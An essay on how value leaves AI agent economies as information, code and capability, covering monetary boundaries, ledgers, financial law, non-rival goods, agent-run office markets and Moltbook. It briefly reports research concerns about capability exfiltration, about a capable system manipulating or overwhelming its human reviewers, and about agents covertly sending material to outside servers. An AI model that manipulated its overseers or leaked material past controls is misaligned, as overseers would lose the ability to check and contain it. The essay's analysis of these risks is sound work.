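# How value leaves AI agent economies as information, code and capability

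## Agent economies, their boundaries and what it means for value to leave

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. An AI agent here is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal for a person or a firm without asking for instructions at each step. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents that use the internet, communicate with people and other agents, negotiate, and send and receive money. They expect the main economic gain to come from lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking that the other side delivered.

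Such markets already exist, though the sums are small. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange OKX followed with a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another, described in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In July, x402, a protocol for building cryptocurrency payments into exchanges between programs, handled about 75 million payments in thirty days, worth $24 million in total, or roughly 32 cents each. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) takes these figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis and adds that they do not yet confirm a consolidated market. At a developers' event in Abu Dhabi, agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid each other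 for services in a dollar-pegged token, for a total of more than $1,000 that day, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). Because the token was pegged to the dollar, the agents were in effect spending dollars, and no boundary separated their trade from the ordinary economy.

### The sandbox economy and its permeability

In computing, a sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word, using "sandbox economy" for an agent economy that is partly separate from the human one. Its permeability is the extent to which developments inside and outside it can influence each other. This definition is broad enough to cover the spread of an idea as well as the spread of a market crash.

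They sort sandbox economies along two dimensions, the first of which is origin. Someone may build such an economy intentionally, for instance to experiment safely, or it may arise spontaneously as people adopt agents for their own reasons. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers some laboratory evidence for the spontaneous route. In its experiments, agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, supported each other temporarily and bargained over access to opportunities. The experimenters created the scarcity, so the result concerns how agents behave once resources are short and leaves open whether whole markets would form unprompted outside the laboratory.

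The other dimension is permeability, which is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a spontaneous and fully permeable economy is just agents taking part in the existing human economy. The other extreme is a deliberately built, sealed test environment. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead towards the first. They also point out that no single actor controls permeability, because it results from the choices of everyone who connects to the economy. Value can therefore leak through one firm's unguarded connections even if ninety-nine other firms guard theirs.

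They argue for a boundary mostly because of financial risk, which they compare to the flash crash of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to supervise, and in a permeable sandbox a similar crash could spill over into the real economy.

Yet the paper says that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents must at some point deal with people and traditional businesses for their work to do anyone any good. Even in the sealed test environments that the paper recommends for higher-risk sectors, testers must at least take what they learn out with them. Some outflow is therefore the purpose of the arrangement, and a boundary has to be judged by what it lets through and on what terms.

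### What the proposed insulation covers

The insulation that *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes is narrower than the broad definition of permeability might suggest. The main proposal is a separate currency that agents would use to trade with each other at high frequency. Regulators would supervise its exchange for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight. Holders might convert the currency into a budget for computing power or real-world actions. In discussing community currencies, which circulate within a town or group, the paper adds a stricter option from earlier work, which is to forbid exchange or cap it at a low limit.

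All of this forms a monetary perimeter, a boundary whose rules take effect when someone makes a payment, converts a currency or creates a financial claim. A claim is a right to be paid later, such as a deposit, a loan or a token that its issuer has promised to redeem. This perimeter suits the danger it was designed for, because financial crises spread through payments and claims.

Other kinds of influence do not depend on the exchange rate, such as the displacement of human workers, which the paper calls perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. If agents take over paralegal work or software development for clients outside the sandbox, the effect reaches the outside economy through the work itself, whatever currency the agents use among themselves.

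The paper treats information mainly as something to trade or keep private. In one scenario, a robot weighing a request pays an agent with a wider view for a summary of where other agents are. For privacy, the paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase while keeping its total budget hidden. This protects users from the agents they bargain with, but it doesn't stop an agent from freely handing over a useful discovery. The paper also proposes automated overseers that monitor the market in real time for fraud, manipulation and systemic risk and can put transactions on hold, but it has no rule about code or know-how crossing the boundary.

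Three months later, four of its seven authors returned to the boundary and proposed considerably broader controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of agents that individually fall short of it. To address that danger, the paper extends insulation to "resource and information controls". Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways. A person would check their outputs, including code execution, external communications and financial transactions, before these affected real-world systems. Each agent's registered role would determine which databases it could query, and firewalls would force requests between sub-markets through a monitored gateway. Overseers would track flows of information as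 well as transactions.

The same authors acknowledge a drawback they call the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let the system's capabilities escape, which they term capability exfiltration. They doubt that human checking would work, since a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or produce more than they could read.

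The literature on sandbox economies considers more than money, but it lacks a way to account for the things that pass a check. The closest either paper comes is a fee in *Distributional AGI Safety* for writing to a shared database. An agent whose contribution was 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, and one that contributed something new and verifiable would pay little. *Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that wider use of the idea would need estimators of information value made for each problem. The fee also applies to information that agents deposit inside the market. Neither paper proposes a method for valuing what leaves, or a rule for the copies that people make of it afterwards.

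### A better routine, and what it is worth

One of the pilot projects that Tomašev and colleagues suggest is managing a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles. Suppose the agents in such a pilot trade delivery slots and charging time for credits, and one agent finds a better routine for scheduling deliveries. Carriers in other cities could use the routine too.

Something close to this has happened, although with a commercial service and no closed economy. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google that improves algorithms. Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that the customer supplies a baseline algorithm and goals, and the agent searches for better solutions. FM Logistic, which operates in more than 14 countries, had already optimised the routes its warehouse workers follow to collect goods. According to Google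 Cloud, the old model made its decisions step by step, which limited coordination across the whole floor, and AlphaEvolve's version improved on it by 10.4%. Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* gives the saving as more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year at one site in Poland, without new buildings or forklift trucks. These figures come from the seller and the customer, but even if they are somewhat inflated, they suggest how much a firm can gain from a better algorithm alone.

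"Value" has at least three meanings here, and switching between them leads to faulty arguments about leakage. It can mean what the holder could earn from the routine (for instance, by licensing it), what outsiders gain by using it, or how much harm a recipient could do with it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the holder's value, the outsider's gain and harm differ. Suppose the agent's owner could license the routine to an outside carrier for $15,000 but instead sells a description of it for $500, and the carrier saves $40,000 in the first year. The holder's value was $15,000, of which the owner collected a thirtieth. The outsider's gain is $40,000 before the payment and $39,500 after it. The $39,500 is the unpaid outflow, meaning the value that outsiders gain from a sandbox economy beyond what they pay for it. None of these figures measures harm. If the description included the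 hours when loaded vans stand unattended, it might be worth a great deal to a thief, and the owner could not lawfully have sold it for that purpose at any price.

The first two meanings easily diverge because the routine is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others. The carrier's use of the routine does not slow any vans in the pilot city. As more carriers adopt it, the total gain to outsiders rises, while the price the owner could charge for it probably falls.

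### Permission and price

Value can leave with or without permission, whether or not anyone pays for it. Outflow is authorised when the people entitled to decide on a release have agreed to it, and unauthorised when material goes out against their rules or without their knowledge. For example, the outflow is authorised if the pilot's operator approves the sale of the description, but unauthorised if an agent slips the same text into a message to an outside server, even though the carrier receiving it may gain just as much.

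The $500 sale belongs with the authorised cases, even though value worth eighty times its price left the economy. Buyers in any market usually pay less than a thing is worth to them, a difference economists call consumer surplus. A large unpaid outflow therefore doesn't prove that the boundary is faulty, and a public body that set up the pilot to improve deliveries everywhere might be delighted with it. The outflow becomes a problem when the designers relied on the price to measure how much value was leaving. Under a $1,000 monthly cap on conversions, for example, the sale would use up half the allowance, and the supervisors would have reason to believe that very little had left.

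### Four ways out for the same routine

The routine can leave the pilot as a report of a few pages explaining the principle, such as that a van should wait until orders have accumulated on neighbouring streets. The carrier's engineers still have to turn the principle into working software, so part of the gain comes from their labour. The report is a single document that a reviewer can read, and it usually involves one payment.

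Value can also leave as a program. The carrier installs it, enters the day's orders and receives a schedule, and nobody on the staff needs to understand why it works. This makes the gain faster and more certain, but the program is harder to review because it may do more than its description covers.

In another version, the routine never crosses the boundary in written form. The carrier sends the agent thousands of scheduling problems, pays a few cents for each solution, and uses the problems and solutions to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The ability it gains is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model can do. Each solution was an authorised sale at the going price, but the carrier also gained some of the ability to produce solutions, which it had not bought. If the terms of sale forbade training, the outflow as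 a whole was unauthorised even though each purchase looked normal.

The routine may also leave with the agent. Many agents keep notes on what worked in earlier tasks. When the pilot ends, the owner assigns the same agent, with its memory intact, to a carrier in another city, where it schedules deliveries the way it has learned. Nobody buys the routine, sets a price for it or prepares a file for release. It may be unclear whether the outflow was authorised, because the operator's rules may cover documents and software but not what an agent remembers.

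## What a boundary built on payments records, and why copying escapes it

The operator of the delivery pilot could set up a monetary boundary with little more than ordinary bookkeeping. It would first define the unit, say a credit that costs one US cent and buys delivery slots and charging time, because the rules can only cover transfers of a defined unit. It would then list every conversion point where credits can be exchanged for something spendable outside the pilot, or the reverse. These might include a desk that sells credits for dollars, an account that pays out dollars and a shop that sells gift cards for credits. If agents can borrow, or can promise to pay an outsider next month, the list must also include those promises, because they let money cross the boundary later.

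At every conversion point the operator then records issue and redemption. Issue creates credits when someone pays in, and redemption cancels them when the operator pays someone out. When one agent buys a charging slot from another, credits pass between two accounts and the total stays where it was. At any moment, therefore,

*credits outstanding = credits issued − credits redeemed.*

The operator can also find the left side of this identity by adding up the balances in all the accounts, and then compare the two results, which accountants call reconciliation. If the accounts hold fewer credits than the identity requires, someone has moved credits to a place the operator can't inspect, or the software has lost some. If they hold more, someone has forged credits, or the operator failed to record an issue. Either way, the operator treats the gap as a leak until somebody explains it.

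The check can detect small discrepancies. Suppose the pilot issues 1,000,000 credits at $0.01 each, for $10,000, and holders redeem 100,000 for $1,000. That leaves 900,000 credits outstanding, backed by $9,000 if the operator has kept the rest of the money in reserve. If the accounts add up to only 899,200 credits, then 800 credits, worth $8, are unaccounted for.

The same figures put a limit on the financial risk. Even if all holders redeemed at once, they could redeem no more than 900,000 credits, and the operator would pay out at most $9,000. The limit fails if an outside bank has lent more than that against the credits, which is why claims have to be on the list. The perimeter also misses some payments. Two owners can agree on a trade inside the pilot and settle it in dollars by bank transfer, so that only the bank has a record of the payment.

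### Where financial law draws the line

Financial regulators look for much the same events that the operator records. The European Central Bank's *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) sorted virtual currencies by whether money could flow in and out. Gold in the online game World of Warcraft was a closed scheme, because players earned it by playing and the publisher forbade them to trade it for real money. People could buy Facebook Credits with ordinary money but could not change them back. They could both buy and sell Bitcoin and Linden dollars, the currency of the virtual world Second Life. The bank also considered whether holders could spend the currency on real goods and services.

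The pilot's credits would form a two-way scheme. If the operator stopped redeeming them, the scheme would become one-way. If it also stopped selling them, the scheme would be closed. The scheduling routine could leave in all three cases. The bank's classification was an analysis with no legal force. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since the end of 2024, introduced binding European Union rules for tokens that use a blockchain or similar technology.

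In March 2013, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the rules against money laundering, issued guidance on virtual currencies. The guidance covers "convertible" virtual currency, which either has an equivalent value in real currency or acts as a substitute for it. FinCEN calls a business that issues such a currency and can redeem it an administrator, and one that trades it for real money or other virtual currency an exchanger. If either accepts and transmits the currency, or buys and sells it, it is a money transmitter and must register and report suspicious transactions. Someone who only spends the currency on goods or services is a user and has no such duties.

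The pilot's operator would probably count as an administrator. An owner who gave the routine away would not even be a user, because no currency moved. FinCEN repeated this reading of the rules in broader guidance in May 2019. Since January 2021, the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind the rules, has itself covered the transmission of "value that substitutes for currency".

US securities law starts from an investment. The Supreme Court still uses the test it set in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), which defines an investment contract as one where a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits from the efforts of others. In that case, people bought strips of a Florida orange grove and left the growing and selling to the promoter. An outsider who copies the scheduling routine has invested nothing and gains no share in anyone's enterprise.

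"Money" can mean more than cash. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Daniel* (1979), the Court accepted that an investment might consist of goods or services, although it held that workers in a compulsory pension plan to which they paid nothing had not made one. Similarly, the EU regulation exempts free tokens from some of its disclosure rules, but does not treat a token as free if the recipient has to provide personal data to get it. In both examples, however, the law counts goods, services or data given in exchange for a financial asset. It does not address a useful program transferred with no asset in exchange.

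Exemptions for closed networks also depend on payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, exempts payment instruments that holders can use only on the issuer's premises or within a limited network of suppliers. When payments through such a network exceed €1 million in twelve months, the issuer must notify the national authority, which then decides whether the exemption applies. The directive is still in force, and the European Commission's 2023 proposal for its successor keeps the exemption. In a version of the pilot where credits bought only the operator's own services, agents would pass the threshold after turning over the $9,000 of outstanding credits fewer than 200 times, which might take a day at machine speed. That trade could be harmless, but a million dollars' worth of savings in other cities would not count towards the threshold.

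The American counterpart for securities is less formal. In April 2019 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told TurnKey Jet, a charter-flight company, that it could sell tokens for flights without registering them. The tokens would cost a dollar each and be usable at once, holders could transfer them only within the company's network, and the company would buy them back only below face value. A staff letter does not bind the courts, but this one describes a well-designed boundary around money. Its conditions do not cover information, so TurnKey would still have met them all if a customer had learned a better way to schedule aircraft and told a rival airline.

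Some laws, such as insider-dealing rules, apply to information whether or not anyone pays for it, but a boundary based on conversions does not use those laws.

### Why a copy leaves the books in order

Suppose an employee drives one of the pilot's vans to another city and sells it for cash. The credit ledger still balances because no credits moved. But the operator can discover the theft at the next stocktake, because the number of vans present should equal the number bought minus the number sold or scrapped, and one is missing. If the employee instead leaves with a copy of the scheduling routine, a non-rival good, the original stays on the operator's server. Both the ledger and the stocktake then balance, however many more copies the employee hands out.

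Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on non-rival goods in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He treated a technology as a set of instructions for working with raw materials. Once someone has borne the cost of devising the instructions, producers can use them over and over at no further cost. Write *F(A, X)* for the output of a delivery firm, where *A* stands for its instructions and *X* for its rival inputs, the things that only one user can have at a time, such as vans, depots and drivers' hours. A firm that doubles its vans, depots and drivers can run both halves on the same routine, so

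*F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).*

If the routine improves at the same time, output more than doubles. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, which is what one more unit of it adds to output. When output rises in proportion to *X* alone, the payments to the drivers and to the owners of the vans and depots use up all of output, leaving nothing for the owner of the instructions, *A*. People who develop instructions for profit therefore need some power to exclude others, so that they can charge more than the cost of making another copy.

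Romer called such goods partially excludable, since the power to exclude depends on technology and law and is seldom complete. In his model, a patent holder can stop others from making the patented product but cannot stop other researchers from studying the design and using what they learn to invent something else. Part of the benefit therefore goes to people who paid nothing, even though the patent is perfectly enforced.

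Kenneth Arrow had shown earlier why information so often sells for less than it is worth, or doesn't sell at all. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he observed that a buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. When an agent offers to sell the routine to a carrier, the carrier asks what it is buying, and the agent explains that vans should wait until orders have accumulated on neighbouring streets. The carrier can then decline the offer and have its own engineers write the software.

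As Arrow pointed out, any buyer of information can reproduce it at little cost and compete with the seller, so the first sale may also be the last at a good price. Legal protection only partly helps, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it. For example, a rival who watches the vans for a week will notice that they wait.

AI agents may ease the first of these problems. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, describes a simulated marketplace in which a buyer's agent reads the goods before deciding whether to buy. If it doesn't buy, it forgets what it read, which a human engineer can't do on request. This works only if someone trustworthy controls the agent's memory, and it protects the seller only until the sale, because a buyer who has paid can still pass the material on.

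Suppose the routine from the invented pilot reaches twenty outside firms, none of which pays for it, and saves each of them $50,000 a year.

| Event | Credits | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 1,000,000 | $10,000 paid in |
| Redemption | 100,000 | $1,000 paid out |
| Credits still outstanding | 900,000 | $9,000 in reserve |
| Twenty firms copy the routine | no entry | $1,000,000 a year saved outside |

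The ledger balances and shows $1,000 leaving, while outsiders gain $1,000,000 a year, a hundred times all the money ever paid into the pilot. Reconciliation correctly finds no gap, because every credit is where it should be.

Tightening the perimeter would not change the bottom row. Even if the operator banned redemption altogether, which would cut recorded outflow to zero, the twenty firms would save as much as before. If another firm got hold of the routine, outsiders would gain another $50,000 a year and the operator would have no payment to record. A cap on credits therefore does not limit what outsiders can gain. That limit depends on how many firms could use the routine and how much each would save.

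The million dollars is a generous estimate. Some of the firms would have found the same routine on their own after a year or two, so their savings from then on can't be credited to the pilot. Adopting the routine also has costs. If the firms compete hard, much of the gain will pass to their customers through lower prices, though those customers are outsiders too. Even if the estimate is cut by nine-tenths to account for all of this, outsiders still gain a hundred times the amount recorded in the ledger.

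Proper payment can make the record more confusing. Suppose the carrier in the earlier example has to pay the $500 in credits. It buys 50,000 of them at the desk, so the operator records an inflow of $500 on the day the routine leaves. When the agent's owner redeems the credits a week later, the operator records an outflow of $500. The net flow over the fortnight is zero, so a supervisor who read only that figure would conclude that nothing had happened between the pilot and the carrier.

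An operator could ask for a description of the goods with every payment. Tomašev and colleagues describe a partial version of this in their robotics scenario, where an agent that sells summaries of other agents' positions uses a blockchain to prove how much information it has traded. Its customers want that proof as a sign that the summaries are reliable. A supervisor could use the same record to see roughly how much information was being traded. But the record would cover each sale, not the copies that buyers make afterwards.

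There is also a case for free copying. Arrow argued that once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for no more than the cost of transmitting it. But few people would then pay to have it produced.

### Two office markets

Two experiments by the AI company Anthropic, with its Claude models as the traders, show what a payment monitor would detect in practice. *Project Deal* (2026) describes one of them, for which Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office who had things to sell in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The employees' Claude agents then posted listings in a Slack channel and haggled there without consulting anyone. The agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees brought in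 the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and exchanged them.

Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out at the end as a gift card, adding what the person's agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. A monitor inside the market would have logged 186 transfers averaging about $22, while one at the boundary, where credit turned into gift cards, would have recorded $6,900 going out, an average of $100 for each of the 69 participants. That total would have been the same if nobody had traded, because every dollar one participant spent went to another. Individual cards are hardly more informative, because someone who sold $80 of belongings and bought $80 of other people's got the same $100 card as someone whose agent did nothing all week.

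Prices reflect value less closely than one might expect, even for ordinary household goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side and honoured the deals from only one. In some versions, it gave a share of participants Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did, a difference that came from the bargaining. A lab-grown ruby went for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item, a noticeable sum when the median price was $12.

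In the most extreme cases, payment did not reflect benefit at all. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which a payments monitor would have logged as a normal sale. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. A colleague's agent accepted after a long negotiation and the outing went ahead, but a monitor would have logged zero dollars, if anything.

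The sequel seems to have done without prices. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published on 24 September, employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. They chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, then sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch and haggle, so that everyone would take home a book they'd enjoy over the summer. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, puts the number of participants at 201. Neither Anthropic's summary nor Realtid's article mentions a budget, price or token. Going by these accounts, no money changed hands, so a payment monitor would have recorded none of the trades, which involved as many as 201 books.

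Anthropic could still measure how well the market had done because it had asked people what they wanted. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat, their agents ordered pairs of those books the same way their owners did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The company could also use these preferences to score outcomes. It told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid, and upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference, or about 0.12.

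An operator can therefore estimate value without prices if it can survey the people who receive that value. Their answers are noisy. Of the 28 people in Project Deal who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. The method also fails once value crosses the boundary, because the operator can't survey an outside firm without knowing that the firm has a copy.

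Counting the books would also have worked as a check, because anyone who gave a book away no longer had it. The count would have missed only what people remembered from books they had read before giving them away.

### Barter and payment in compute

The swapped books belong to a middle category of goods that are valuable and scarce but don't appear in a currency ledger. How much of an agent economy might run on such swaps depends partly on whether agents can barter at scale. Imas and Krishnan, an economist and a technology writer, tested this by giving each agent one good and a wish for a different one. Each agent acted once per round for several rounds and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

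Two agents bartered well enough, but with eight to twelve, fewer than half of trades succeeded. Barter needs a coincidence of wants, in which each side has what the other is looking for, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of traders, from 28 among eight agents to 66 among twelve. A central planner helped only slightly. The agents were then allowed to write IOUs, but these never began to circulate as money, even though the agents could explain in conversation why that would be sensible. Once the experimenters added an exchange with money, every trade went through, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. For eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

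Imas and Krishnan concede that their exchange ran without friction, unlike real exchanges. Project Swap also complicates the picture. Anthropic reports that its agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic spread the participants over several trading floors. Books were also plausibly easier to trade, because a reader can be happy with any of several dozen novels, while an agent in the barter experiment wanted one particular good. This flexibility makes a coincidence of wants far more likely.

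If large markets in scarce goods do need money, that helps the monetary perimeter, because those markets will leave ledger entries even if nobody designed them for surveillance. The same argument doesn't apply to copies, because an agent that hands out a copy of a routine still has the routine, while one that trades away its only charging slot has to get something it wants in return. The agent can give copies to one party or fifty, even if they have nothing to offer, so the need for a coincidence of wants, which keeps barter small, doesn't limit copying.

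Agents would probably find compute the most useful thing to receive in barter, since they run on it. In the robotics scenario of Tomašev and colleagues, one robot compensates another for time and energy, but the payment is still made in the currency, as it is with the compute budget they propose. An agent could instead accept compute directly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a carrier gets the scheduling program by letting the agent run its own jobs on the carrier's servers for 500 hours, when an hour rents for $2. The agent has received $1,000 worth of computing and the carrier has a program that saves it $50,000 a year, without anyone buying or redeeming a credit.

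The operator can close part of this gap. A processor busy with one job can't do another at the same time, so compute is a rival good, and a meter can count it. An identity like the one for credits would apply:

*hours used = hours bought + hours received from others − hours left over.*

If the agent's jobs took 800 hours and the operator can account for only 300, someone else supplied the other 500, and the operator can ask who and why. This check requires a log of every job the agent runs, including jobs on other people's machines, and the carrier has no obvious reason to share its records. It also requires a price, which varies by chip type and from month to month. Auditors routinely handle practical problems like these.

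Tax authorities have dealt with barter for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service treats the fair market value of what each side receives as income, and it requires organised barter exchanges to report their members' trades. The pilot's operator could adopt the same rule and record the 500 hours as a payment of $1,000. This would be an improvement, because the operator would know about the trade. But its estimate of the value that left would be as poor as it would have been for a cash sale, with $1,000 recorded against savings of $50,000 a year.

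A firm that gets its copy for free has no barter to report either. Its gain appears only in its own accounts, as lower spending on fuel and wages, and is hard to distinguish from savings due to a mild winter or cheaper diesel.

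## Information that leaves: results, prices and private data

When outside firms copy a scheduling routine, they save money because they make better decisions than before. Decision theory values information in the same way. A signal is worth the payoff someone can expect when acting on it, minus the best payoff they could expect without it:

*V = E[maxₐ E(u(a) | s)] − maxₐ E(u(a)).*

Here *a* is an action, *u(a)* is its payoff, *s* is the signal, and *E* is the average over whatever is still unknown. In the first term, the person picks the best action after seeing the signal. In the second, they pick one action without seeing the signal.

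Suppose an investment will either gain or lose $100 million, with equal odds. Without more information, the expected payoff is zero whether the investor invests or stays out. If an agent can reliably predict whether the investment will succeed, the investor can invest only when the answer is yes, gaining $100 million half the time and nothing the other half. This raises the expected payoff to $50 million, so the single yes-or-no answer is worth $50 million.

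The same yes-or-no answer can be worth much less. If the agent is right only 75% of the time, the value falls to $25 million, and if it is right no more often than a coin flip, the answer is worth nothing. The value also depends on what the recipient already believes. An investor who already thinks success is 90% likely would invest anyway and expect to make $80 million. A perfect answer raises that to $90 million, so this investor should pay no more than $10 million for it. A terabyte of delivery logs that changes nobody's decision is worth nothing, so an operator who measured outgoing traffic in bytes would learn little about how much value was leaving.

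*V* corresponds to the outsider's gain before any payment. To calculate it, the operator would need to know the outsider's options, beliefs and payoffs, which are hard to learn even for a known customer and practically impossible for a stranger reading a public web page.

### Results delivered on purpose

Information leaves most directly when its owner publishes it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, which can group a main result with alternative proofs or consequences. Many proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets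 a computer check each step. For ten families, OpenAI added summaries of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI did not release the model itself. It released the manuscripts under an open-source licence but did not disclose the model's name or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose both, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. Readers thus got 372 families of answers for free but could not use the model to get more. OpenAI's laboratory is not an agent economy, but a sealed research sandbox would similarly aim to release its findings while keeping the system that produced them inside.

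The value of the findings depends on who can act on them. A mathematician who had planned to spend a year on one of the problems can drop it if she trusts the proof. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Lean can confirm that an argument is logically sound, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is new and worth knowing.

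Checking proofs takes time, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* describes worries that there will be too many papers for the people able to check them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A proof that experts can't follow or trust is like an agent that is right only some of the time, so ten clear papers could be worth more than several hundred obscure ones.

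OpenAI had earlier published a smaller batch of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In it, the company says that a disproof it shared in May had already inspired further work. The disproof concerned a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but follow-up work of this kind would be evidence that a published result had value to outsiders.

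OpenAI may also gain from giving the papers away. Information Age points out that the company is planning to go public, and impressive mathematics could help convince investors that its models are approaching general intelligence.

### Prices that anyone can read

An owner decides whether to publish a result. Observers can learn from prices whether or not the traders want them to.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the consequences in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, a risky asset returns *u = θ + ε*. Any trader can learn *θ* in advance by paying a research cost *c*, but nobody can learn *ε*. When *θ* is high, the traders who did the research buy more and push up the price, *P*. The other traders see the high price and infer that the news is probably good. They can't be certain, because the asset's supply also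 varies at random and a high price may only reflect a small supply.

Suppose that all traders are equally averse to risk, and let *a* measure that aversion. Under the model's assumptions, a trader gains nothing by doing research once its cost reaches

*c = (1/2a) ln[Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ)].*

Var(*u* | *P*) is the uncertainty left after seeing only the price, and Var(*u* | *θ*) is the uncertainty left after doing the research. With *a* at 0.001 per dollar, research is worth about $347 if the price leaves twice as much uncertainty as research would, and about $48 if it leaves only 10% more. If the price revealed everything research would, research would be worth nothing and nobody would pay for it. But then the price would have no research to reflect, and doing research would become profitable again. The market settles where prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, so that their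 remaining advantage covers the cost of their research.

In the delivery pilot, an agent might pay $40 for a forecast of concert crowds and book charging slots near the stadium before the rush, driving up their price. A taxi company outside the pilot sees the higher price on a public page and sends ten cars to the stadium. The company has gained from the forecast without holding any credits, but the ledger shows only an ordinary purchase of charging slots.

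The agent may lose nothing by this. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people who read the price reduce the reward for research because they trade in the same market as those who did it. The taxi company doesn't bid for chargers. If it had vans in the pilot, its bids would raise what the agent pays, and the agent's owner might not bother with a forecast next time. An operator who wants agents to keep doing research should therefore worry less about spectators who only watch than about those who also trade.

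### Watching the agents of Moltbook

Observers can also read what agents write. The home page of Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents that opened in January 2026, includes the line "Humans welcome to observe", according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of Moltbook's agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collector that requests the latest 50 posts every two minutes and never posts, comments or votes. In 78 days it gathered 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments. Coverage was uneven, and the team estimates that the collector caught fewer than a tenth of the day's posts during a surge on 9 February.

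Much of the collected text was junk. Keyword patterns marked 64.1% of posts as related to cryptocurrency, and 14.3% shared a title with another post by the same agent. But in a separate collection covering 12 days, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found what looked like passwords, API keys and seed phrases. An API key lets a program use a service on someone's account, and a seed phrase is a list of words, often twelve, that gives whoever has it control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Pattern matching can't show whether any of them worked, but a single valid seed phrase for a well-funded wallet could have been worth more to a thief than all the other posts together.

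Researchers also learned how agents behave in groups. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of each community. Both marketers and sociologists could use that finding. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cautions that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some of what looks like agents' own behaviour therefore reflects their owners' choices.

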